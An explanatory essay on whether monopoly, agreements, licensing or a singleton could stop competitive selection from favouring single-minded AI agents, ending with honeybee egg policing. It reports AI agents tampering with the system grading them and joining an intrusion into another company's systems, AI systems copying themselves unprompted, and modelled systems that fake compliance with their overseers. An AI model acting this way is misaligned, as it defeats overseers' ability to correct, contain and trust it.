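# Could monopoly, agreement, licensing or a single dominant system suspend competitive selection on AI agents?

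## What competitive selection is and why it might favour coherent AI agents

Selection is a process in which variants pass on their traits and succeed at different rates, so that some traits become more common. Darwin described it in living things, but the definition doesn't require genes, and economists have long used it to explain which firms and products survive. Competitive selection is selection in which rival firms, states or agents gain resources at one another's expense. When a bakery that opens at six takes customers from one that opens at eight, early opening becomes more common in the town, even if no baker understands why.

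The idea that machines might undergo something similar is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The English novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. The idea now concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies compete to sell them, and governments compete to use them. Some researchers expect this competition to favour agents that pursue one goal consistently over agents with many loosely connected motives. That consistency would help agents get work done but make their mistakes harder to correct, since an agent that directs everything it does toward one goal has reason to resist anyone who wants to change that goal. This has prompted interest in whether a monopoly, an agreement among rivals, a licensing regime, or a single AI system far ahead of all others could remove the competitive pressure. The extreme case is what the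 philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants survive or reproduce more than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions.

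The market produces variation, because firms and armies adapt agents to different jobs, with different instructions and limits, and the agents end up differing in their goals and in how well they plan. Agents can inherit traits without biological reproduction. A new version resembles the old one whether a developer modifies last year's model or trains a new one from scratch with the old architecture and data. Rivals also copy one another. Agents differ in success because buyers adopt the more accurate or cheaper ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Microsoft used its monopoly to keep Internet Explorer on people's machines, but users left once pages stopped working in it. Microsoft's current browser runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, the rival that won.

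In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, finance researchers at MIT, apply the biological terms to AI. A variant is a modified model or agent, and reproductive success means that somebody tests it and keeps it. They also allow for later models inheriting what earlier ones learned, as Lamarck wrongly thought animals did.

All three conditions are easy to set up on purpose. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic questions. Every agent used the same language model and differed only in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Agents earned money for answering, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents whose prompts were reworded copies of those of the five most profitable agents. In one market a wrong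 answer carried a heavy fine, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers carried no fine but agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. Accuracy in that market fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" discouraged agents from writing out the working that helps them get sums right. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so none of them can have been scheming.

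### Shards and coherent maximizers

A shard is a learned influence on an agent's decisions that is active in some contexts. It is formed by past reinforcement, a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. The term comes from shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, LawrenceC uses the example of a baby who has learned to like juice. The baby's "juice shard" is active when a pouch of juice is nearby and dormant most of the rest of the time. The shard doesn't make plans itself. It steers the baby's planning towards juice in ways that have worked before, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind at a good moment, so it can't use a trick the baby has never stumbled on. An agent made of shards has many such influences, and they can conflict.

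A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices in all situations serve one consistent ranking of outcomes. Decision theorists express this ranking in numbers and call it a utility function. A satellite navigation system comes close within its small domain, because it ranks every route by arrival time alone and proposes the fastest.

### Why rivalry might favour consistency

Set out in steps, the claim is this:

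1. Rival companies and states need results. Those whose agents achieve less lose customers, money or security to those whose agents achieve more.
2. An agent that pursues one goal consistently achieves more than an equally capable agent whose motives work against one another.
3. Developers keep, copy and imitate the agents that achieve more.
4. So consistent agents make up a growing share of all agents.

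A monopoly or a treaty would affect one part of this argument, the need for results. The idea that consistency is an advantage rests on the waste that inconsistency causes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay ten pence for each exchange. Starting with tea, this person pays to switch to cocoa, then to coffee, then back to tea, and has spent thirty pence to end up with the same drink. An agent whose motives undo each other's work loses time and money in much the same way, and over a task lasting weeks the losses could add up.

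In the copying step, developers cannot select directly for consistency, because they see only results on the tasks they happen to test. A participant in the discussion under LawrenceC's summary compares this to hiring a dog-sitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but cannot select directly for how the sitter will behave alone in the house. Consistency would therefore have to spread as a by-product of selection for results, as bad arithmetic did under selection for brevity in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. Bad arithmetic spread there because accuracy and token use were tightly linked, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. The argument about maximizers depends on a comparable link between consistency and results on the tasks that rivals pay for.

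Hendrycks gave an early version of the evolutionary argument, but he predicted selfishness rather than coherence. By selfishness he meant behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, if one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will generally do better, so companies that keep the stricter rule lose ground. The strength of this pressure depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many varied systems there are and how intense the economic or military competition is.

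Hendrycks is closer to a critic on coherence. In an appendix, he contrasts the evolutionary view with the older picture of a fanatical optimizer, and notes that taking an objective to extremes can lower an agent's fitness. He also says that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could in principle "thwart natural selection", but he thinks a well-intentioned monopoly is highly improbable. In his story of one, a fictional laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it on such reasonable terms that others have little incentive to develop their own, and shapes nearly all agents according to its own good intentions.

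### Domestication, missing models and messy minds

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this alone implies little. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders decided which dogs had puppies, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Developers likewise decide which models to train, release and withdraw; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Ruthless market competition does not change this by itself. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punished carelessness. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy.

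Boudry and Friederich also caution that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its inner workings are more opaque. They note that "domesticated" AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality. They also warn that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral" and Hendrycks's worry would apply in full.

The domestication analogy is a persuasive reply about selfishness, but much less so about coherence. Breeders select for what buyers want, and buyers may well want agents that keep to one purpose through a month of work. If so, domestication would produce consistent agents as surely as blind selection would, and probably faster. The analogy is also useful because it draws attention to the breeder and what it rewards once rivals are gone.

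Boudry returned to the dispute in a 2026 commentary. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They also distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call that distinction useful but hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

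The economist Tyler Cowen made a different complaint in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He asked for a formal model, arguing that evolutionary biology and economics have plenty of them and that people shouldn't leap to extreme conclusions from words alone. He wanted any such model to account for people spreading the AIs that please them, at least early on, and setting contracts for AIs as employers do for staff. If the AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

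Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model of roughly this kind in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Each AI instance either helps people, which uses a fraction *c* of its resources, or spends everything on its own replication. People reward instances, or restore them after a failure, and direct this support to helpers with accuracy *s*. If people cannot tell helpers from the rest (*s* = 1/2), selection never favours helping, because all AI lineages share the benefits of a thriving humanity while only the helpers give up resources. If people can tell, selection favours full helpfulness whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. For example, if accuracy is 90% and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, the reward must be at least 12.5% of normal yield. Smaller rewards can still sustain some helping as insurance, because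 instances that share the same software tend to fail together and people preferentially restore the ones that helped.

So pleasing people can be a winning strategy, as Cowen supposed, but only while people judge accurately and AI systems still need them. The model's agents differ in how often they help, not in how coherent they are, so it does not compare a maximizer with a bundle of shards.

The most direct objection to the argument is that capable agents need not become maximizers. Evolution selected animals for the number of descendants they left for hundreds of millions of years, yet it produced creatures that value play, safety and friendship for their own sake, and more in some circumstances than in others. If a single fixed ranking of outcomes were what competition favoured, it is odd that no animal seems to have evolved one. Present AI systems are also trained by reinforcing what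 worked in the past, and there is little reason to expect this to give them one permanent goal.

There are three decent replies to this objection. First, animals cannot rewrite their own minds, whereas an AI agent might unify its motives by reflecting on them. Second, an agent with mixed motives can build a maximizer without becoming one. Third, coherence comes in degrees, so the argument needs only that the more consistent of two agents tends to win. The third reply defends the premise but weakens the conclusion, because selection for consistency may stop well short of a true maximizer, once the drawbacks of further consistency outweigh its benefits.

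The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that an open environment has too many possible outcomes for any physically possible computer to evaluate a complete utility function. If he is right, selection must stop short of producing fully coherent maximizers. Heylighen also holds that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. But agents can evidently go a long way in pursuit of a score without any biological drive. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company's production systems. On this evidence, a drift towards somewhat more single-minded agents is plausible, but a drift all the way to coherent maximizers remains a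 conjecture.

### Four levels of selection

Selection on AI agents can take place at four levels. During training, an algorithm strengthens some of a network's behaviours and weakens others. A developer's staff compare versions of its models and choose one to release. Customers and investors move their money between developers, and economic and military strength shifts between states.

Of the four levels of selection, only selection among developers and selection among states need rivals. A company with no competitor still trains its models and chooses between versions, so a monopoly leaves the other two levels in place. It may change the fitness function, which is the rule, designed or not, that determines which traits help a variant spread. Staff under competitive pressure release the version that will sell. Without that pressure, they might release the version that is cheapest to run,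 that management likes, or that attracts the least attention from the government.

Users can also select among AI agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 people who each ran an AI assistant. From time to time, a user compared payoffs with a random peer, and the more the peer's payoff exceeded their own, the more likely they were to copy the peer's choice of model and instructions. The population ended up fluctuating around a stable mix that nobody had chosen. Such copying could continue even if one company supplied every assistant, provided it offered more than one model or let users write their own instructions.

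### Suspended, redirected and reversed selection

A simple example illustrates what suspending selection would mean. Suppose consistent agents start with 10% of the market, so their odds (their share divided by everyone else's share) are 1 to 9, and these odds multiply by 1.05 in each round, or generation of products. After *n* rounds the odds are 1.05ⁿ/9, which reaches 1, an even split, after about 45 rounds. Now suppose something interrupts the competition after round 20, when the agents' share has reached 23%.

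| What happens after round 20 | Round 20 | Round 40 | Round 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% advantage continues | 23% | 44% | 67% |
| Suspended: the advantage vanishes | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Redirected: success now depends on a regulator's test, which happens to give consistent agents a 2% advantage | 23% | 30% | 39% |
| Reversed: the odds divide by 1.05 each round | 23% | 10% | 4% |

Suspended selection neither favours nor penalises consistency, so consistent agents keep the market share they gained in the first 20 rounds. If competition later resumes on the old terms, they need only 25 more rounds to reach half the market, so the suspension delays their spread only by its own length. Reversing selection undoes the earlier gains, but somebody has to keep penalising consistency for as long as it took to spread.

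Even if selection were suspended, the mix of agents would not stay exactly the same. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of random survivors. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it may also reflect a bias in how the model rewrites prompts. On average, fewer than seven of the 20 founding lineages survived. Luck would matter at least as much with a handful of frontier developers (the companies and state projects that train the most capable models of their time). Real markets are also unlikely to give any trait a steady 5% advantage. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which models selection among whole lineages of models, says its assumptions are more plausible for small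 laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

Redirected selection is harder to predict, because its effect on a trait depends on what the new standard rewards. In a numerical example from Lo and Zhao, people restrict the replication of AI systems according to whether they judge the systems to be working for them. Genuine compliance reduces a system's growth by 10% and faking it by 15%, and the judges are wrong one time in ten. If the penalty removes less than about 12% of a system's growth, systems that ignore people still grow fastest. Between 12% and 56%, genuinely compliant systems grow fastest. A harsher penalty than that favours fakers, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and fakers never are.

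In the model, controls change the shares of the different types, but not which type selection favours once the controls end. If helping people lowers a type's reproduction by 5% per training cycle and brings no offsetting benefit, a helpful type that starts out as common as a selfish one will make up about 7% of the population after 50 cycles. Selection cannot spread a type that has vanished altogether, but this gives little protection with software, because a developer can restore an old version from storage.

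### Four questions for each case

These distinctions give four questions to put to any historical or present-day case in which somebody limited competition.

- Which competition stopped? Firms may stop fighting over customers and go on fighting over government contracts, and a country may disarm at home while its neighbours do not.
- What was selected for afterwards? The answer separates a suspension from a redirection, and it often lies in who hands out the money or the permissions.
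- How was the limit enforced? Relevant here are the penalties for breaking it and verification, the means by which the parties could check that the others complied.
- What ended it? A limit may fall to an outside rival, a new technology or a change of mind among those who kept it, and how far the old trait had declined by then decides how quickly it can return.

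## The argument that only a world-level authority can stop selection

Competition continues wherever a limit on it does not apply. A government can tell its own companies which AI agents they may build but has much less say over foreign companies, and a treaty binds only the states that sign it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that such limits would therefore fail, and that only a singleton could control evolution.

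The paper is mostly about uploads, human minds running as software, which could copy themselves almost instantly. Bostrom imagines uploads competing for work by outsourcing more and more of their mental functions to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they lose out to the others, and in the end there may be nobody left who is conscious. In a milder version, everyone stays conscious but does nothing except drab, repetitive work.

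Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and an enjoyment of play, art and friendship. He argues that if competition would eliminate these agents by default, only a world-level power could prevent it, though he doesn't predict that they will vanish. The same reasoning applies to any trait that puts its owner at a disadvantage. An AI agent's loosely connected motives would be such a trait if competition does reward consistency.

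### Preventing unwanted variants or making them less fit

Bostrom sees two ways for a society to stop an unwanted variant from taking over. It can keep the variant from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that the variant no longer wins.

Preventing unwanted variants from arising is hard, even among software minds. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes negligible, and an upload can check that a copy is identical before running it. But minds also change as they learn, grow, add abilities and exchange modules, and nobody can foresee what every combination will do. To rule out surprises, a society would have to forbid individual experiment altogether, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. The unwanted variant also already exists, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could.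 Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example in laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Present AI agents have the same difficulty, since customers adapt even identical copies of a model to different jobs.

The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Banning outsourcing would be a crude way to do this, because it would also stop outsourcing where it is most productive. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the government could set the tax high enough for the eudaemonic type to thrive. The tax needn't fall on every non-eudaemonic agent, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. Only those that threaten to shrink the eudaemonic agents' niche are a danger.

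In the earlier example, where consistent agents had a 5% advantage, a tax that cut their growth by a little under 5% would suspend selection, because 1.05 × 0.952 is about 1. A heavier tax would reverse selection, and a lighter one would only slow it. Whoever set the rate would need to know how large the advantage was and which agents had it. Consistency is hard to measure from outside, and in Lo and Zhao's model a harsh penalty applied by fallible judges ended up favouring fakers.

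Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic life could simply pay for it themselves. The more productive agents might rob the others, openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. The eudaemonic agents' own preferences might change over time. And if everybody wants such agents to exist in the distant future, each person can leave the expense to others, so nobody pays.

### Why a local power cannot keep the policy

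Suppose one country adopts the tax and its neighbours do not. Selection among its own agents now favours the eudaemonic type, but the tax makes the country less productive, and selection starts to work among countries instead. If two economies start equal and the taxed economy grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%, the taxed economy has about a third of their combined output after 70 years and an eighth after 200. Bostrom notes that the "long run" could be much shorter in a population that copies itself within days.

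He allows one exception, which deserves more attention than he gives it. If a policy also maximises a country's productivity, rivals gain no advantage by doing without it. For example, if single-minded agents caused enough expensive accidents, a country that restrained them might outcompete its rivals, as careful airlines did.

Where restraint does weaken a country, the country may abandon it before being overtaken. Leaders who can see that a policy will ruin their position in thirty years have a reason to drop it now, while they can still save that position. Foresight can thus quickly produce a change that selection would have taken a long time to bring about. It also makes restraint vulnerable to bad forecasts. A government that wrongly believes a rival is racing ahead has the same reason to abandon restraint as one that is right, so verification matters even when every party intends to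 comply.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, describes two effects of competition over a technology that speeds up growth but is dangerous. The countries or companies most willing to take shortcuts on safety gain power, and more conscientious ones may lower their standards to keep up. An observer who looked only for careful developers going out of business would miss the second effect, because those developers stay in business but are no longer careful.

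### What a singleton has to do, and what could be one

A singleton has no outside rivals, but it must also prevent challenges from within. A type of agent that grows quickly inside its territory could eventually become strong enough to overturn its constitution. To prevent this, the singleton would have to keep adjusting the fitness function within its territory, perhaps with separate tax codes for fast-growing agents and others, and a ban on creating the most dangerous agents. Colonists in other star systems could also become outside rivals. Bostrom suggests that the singleton send out only colonists with a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass this desire on, and that it postpone expansion until it knows how to make them.

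Bostrom lists several forms that a singleton could take:

- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- an overwhelmingly powerful and benevolent superintelligent machine
- a widely held moral code that includes provisions for its own stability and enforcement.

A world-level authority could also be quite minimal. It could let the world's inhabitants experiment and leave most of their lives alone, as long as it kept the ability to step in later.

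Bostrom's list is broad enough that an agreement reliably binding every significant power would itself be a singleton. His argument therefore allows that an agreement could work, provided it covers everyone who matters and holds against defectors at home and abroad. Bostrom considers a war among shifting coalitions, some of which include eudaemonic agents. If advanced minds could permanently and verifiably commit themselves to an alliance, the eudaemonic members of the winning side would be safe afterwards. He counts that alliance as a kind of singleton and recommends creating a singleton without the war.

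None of this makes a singleton desirable. Bostrom says in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that one could be good, bad or neutral, and he warns in the 2004 paper that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because it would have no rivals to fall behind if its rulers let the economy and science stagnate. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might "rot" for lack of competition, as firms, legal systems and software seem to do. On his view, suspending selection among states would also remove something that keeps them working.

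### Assadi's three ways out

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi treats a singleton as one possibility among several. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one where competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi judges this by what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, and a compromise that leaves them all somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen.

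The spread of farming is the historical example. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Most people would probably have voted against the change, but nobody could hold a vote on it.

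An evolutionary future need not be a bad one. Assadi's definition concerns only whether anybody chose that future, and leaves open whether it would be good. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced human values themselves to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until limited resources stop them.

For this reason, competition that someone deliberately sets up doesn't create an evolutionary future. When a city invites bus companies to bid for its routes, the companies compete hard and the inefficient ones disappear. But the city set up the contest for a purpose and can rewrite the rules if the buses stop running at night. A world authority could likewise keep AI developers competing to make better products. The authority would have to keep watching the contest, because even a deliberately designed one can reward the wrong trait.

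Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government with a monopoly on force could forbid profitable practices that have unwanted long-term effects. Existing international bodies have far less power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it cannot compel the country to stop. A world government might form if states gradually handed over power, or if one state conquered the rest after a burst of growth. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% through the industrial revolution, and a similar jump from 15% could leave one country with nearly all of it. A world government would also have to last. Even a million years of rule would cover only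 a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth can support life.

**Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent parties sometimes restrain themselves without a higher authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats wouldn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day. The fishers monitored the system themselves, which must have been easier because each spot had a rightful occupant who would notice an intruder. Assadi gives the campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals as an example of coordination among states.

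States find it harder to make such agreements when they cannot trust one another's information or promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but nothing stops the stronger country from making new demands once its share has made it even stronger. An agreement to slow AI development could have the same weakness if it left one side better able to break it.

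Technology might help countries keep agreements. They could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheat, or jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement automatically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such commitments could be made to last even after both sides had come to regret them. The commitments would also depend on software that rivals had written together, which can be risky. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants wrote innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones.

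If defending is much easier than attacking, a group can ignore its competitors and still decide how it will live. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but they could not reach some remote islands until navigation improved. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life, and some still live that way. Assadi uses North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, to show that nuclear weapons and artillery can give a poor state influence far beyond its wealth. These weapons also help North Korea survive policies that have left it poor.

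Outer space might favour defenders more strongly. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that even between neighbouring stars, distance makes attacks take more resources and gives attackers less reason to attack, and that defenders could surround their system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Nobody has tested any of this. In a discussion of a talk by Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition, one commenter put the chance that space favours defence at perhaps 80%.

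A defensive advantage is the clearest exception to the claim that only a world-level authority can stop selection, since it requires no authority at all. However, Bostrom distinguishes between losing one's resources and keeping them while others take everything else, and a defensive advantage prevents only the first. The islanders, for example, kept their islands while farmers took the continents. That might satisfy someone who wants a refuge for agents with mixed motives, but a strong defence in one country would not stop maximizers from becoming the most common kind of agent elsewhere.

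### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into an inequality. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, it must be at least as probable as their joint absence:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that strong coordination also fails if there is no world government, and a 60% chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. The bound is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about one in three.

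The estimate is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still allow competition. The later probabilities are conditional because the failures can share causes. For instance, a world too suspicious to form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be under 37% for the bound to fall below 5%. Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires quite specific and confident beliefs about the future.

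These figures assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses power to uncontrolled AI before competition can have its effect. If there were a 10% chance of one or the other, the bound would fall to 0.336 × 0.9, or about 0.30. The assumption that the absence of all three conditions inevitably leads to an evolutionary future matters more. If it did so only half the time, the bound would fall to 0.168. The bound therefore depends heavily on whether restraint always loses when nothing protects it.

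### Does restraint always lose?

Plenty of restraint persists today even though it puts those who practise it at a disadvantage. Many countries, for example, have survived while restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels leads to lost working hours and more medical care.

Assadi suggests that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to weed out such choices. A trait needs time to spread through a population, and it won't finish spreading if the conditions that favour it change first. In the earlier example, the consistent agents would have stopped at 15% of the market if a new technology had removed their advantage after ten rounds.

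This argument is decent for institutions, which take decades to rise and fall, but weaker for software. It depends on how many rounds of selection fit between one upheaval and the next. AI may make upheavals more frequent, but agents can be replaced much faster than governments. Consistency might also be useful in every technological era, in which case a new era would not undo earlier selection for it. Assadi also warns that the reprieve could end if technological change slows.

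A different reply accepts that competition will be fierce but denies that it selects against good values. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an early version, from 2012, about the settlement of space. Settlers who want to fill the universe with happy lives can expand as quickly as those who care only about expanding, then create those lives once the territory is secure. Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) extends the argument to anyone who cares about the distant future, since they have a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they eventually want to do with them. On this view, selection favours patience over selfishness, much as patient investors end up with most of the money.

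Christiano gives two reasons why history looks so different. Animals, he says, don't work backwards from distant goals, so the ones that spread had immediate drives to eat, fight and breed. Humans, for their part, cannot copy their values faithfully into their children. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because it can grow only by hiring staff, whose values over time pull it back towards those of the general population. Machines that planned far ahead and passed on their goals exactly would escape both limitations.

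The reply works only if the competition ends at some point. An agent that always behaves exactly like its ruthless rivals might as well be one of them. Assadi therefore discusses the strategy under defensive advantage, where the agent competes until it is safe and then stops. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that joining a strong alliance may bring more lasting influence than standing apart. An altruist who compromises with an alliance may then be hard to tell from a loyal member who believes the alliance does good, even before the competition ends.

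If Christiano's reply is right, AI agents with a variety of goals can survive competition, but only if they can hold a goal steady and put off acting on it for a very long time. Agents that can do this are close to coherent maximizers, while an agent made of shards is badly suited to it. So even if competition doesn't favour particular goals, as Christiano argues, it may still favour agents that pursue one goal consistently.

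Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, agrees that far-sighted altruists might survive but expects them to remain a minority. Corporations and states also plan strategically, and Tomasik doubts that caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as altruists, and rich ones can invest in AI companies today. Values also drift when selection on them is weak. Human values keep changing even though they now face little evolutionary pressure, outside a few cases such as religious rules about having children.

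Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, a standard model of selection. A group's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is how fast the group spreads and *f̄* is the population's average. Suppose patient altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, against 1 for people who care mainly about the near term. The altruists make up 10% of the population within five years and 60% within ten. Crawford then adds patient fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would keep such a lead permanently. But the example shows that selection for patience favors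 patient people whatever their values, including fanatics.

Competing first and pursuing one's values later works only if the values survive the competition, a problem that would also affect the fanatics. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among rivals, even if they could manage as a singleton.

Preserving its goals slows an agent down whenever it improves itself or builds a successor. It can't rely on exact copying, because the successor is meant to be different. An agent that insists on passing on its exact goals has to test each new design and reject powerful ones that it cannot verify. A rival that is content for any successor of its own to flourish can adopt such designs immediately. If testing reduces the careful agent's growth by 2% in each round, its odds against the careless one halve in about 34 rounds. Competition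 might then favour agents with a moderate attachment to their goals, strong enough to pass something on but too weak to hinder growth.

This would put coherent maximizers at a disadvantage, since they would want to guard a fixed goal. The size of the disadvantage would depend on how much effort it takes to check a successor's values. If checks took little effort and were reliable, rivals could keep agreements more easily, but one of the main disadvantages of having a single permanent goal would also disappear.

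## Biological cases: policing inside colonies and flightless birds on islands

A singleton would have to restrain fast-growing agents within it. Animals and insect colonies face a similar problem because their parts can multiply at the expense of the whole. Biologists have studied how bodies and colonies suppress this internal competition and how that affects their ability to compete with rivals. They have also measured what happens to a trait when the danger that made it useful disappears, as with flight in birds that settled on islands with few predators.

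### Honeybees that destroy one another's eggs

A honeybee colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters. Workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher explained this through relatedness, which measures how much ancestry two animals share. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen mated with, because workers with different fathers are half-sisters. With *n* equally successful mates it is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*), which gives 0.375 for one mate, 0.25 for two and 0.15 for ten. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker does best genetically by laying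 eggs herself and preventing her sisters from doing so. Every sister is in the same position, so they police one another.

In the 1989 experiments, fewer than one in 100 worker-laid eggs survived. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured policing in four ordinary colonies. Their queens carried an uncommon variant of an enzyme, which made it possible to distinguish most worker-laid eggs from the queen's. Of nearly 2,000 male eggs, 12 could not have been the queen's. Visscher also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. Workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute. At that rate, half are gone after 27 minutes and about 4% remain after two hours. After allowing for eggs that disappeared before anyone could collect them, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs. Because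 the estimate rests on so few eggs, the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%.

Some workers still try to reproduce despite policing, but they gain almost nothing by it, which may be why so few try. Visscher estimated that fewer than one worker in 10,000 could account for all the worker-laid eggs.

Policing workers also kill some of the queen's eggs by mistake. In earlier experiments, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's. However, researchers had moved those eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014) left the queen's eggs where she had laid them. Over two days, workers wrongly removed only 9.6% of the eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. The queen replaced most of the lost eggs within three days.

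Policing relies on workers being able to tell who laid an egg, and some bees evade it. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare "anarchistic" lineages whose workers lay eggs with high levels of the chemicals found on a queen's eggs. Workers of the Cape honeybee can imitate a queen's scents so well that bees of another African subspecies treat them as queens.

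Policing normally ends when a colony loses its queen and fails to rear another. Workers then stop destroying eggs, many of them start laying, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks) reports one unusual colony that continued policing without a queen.

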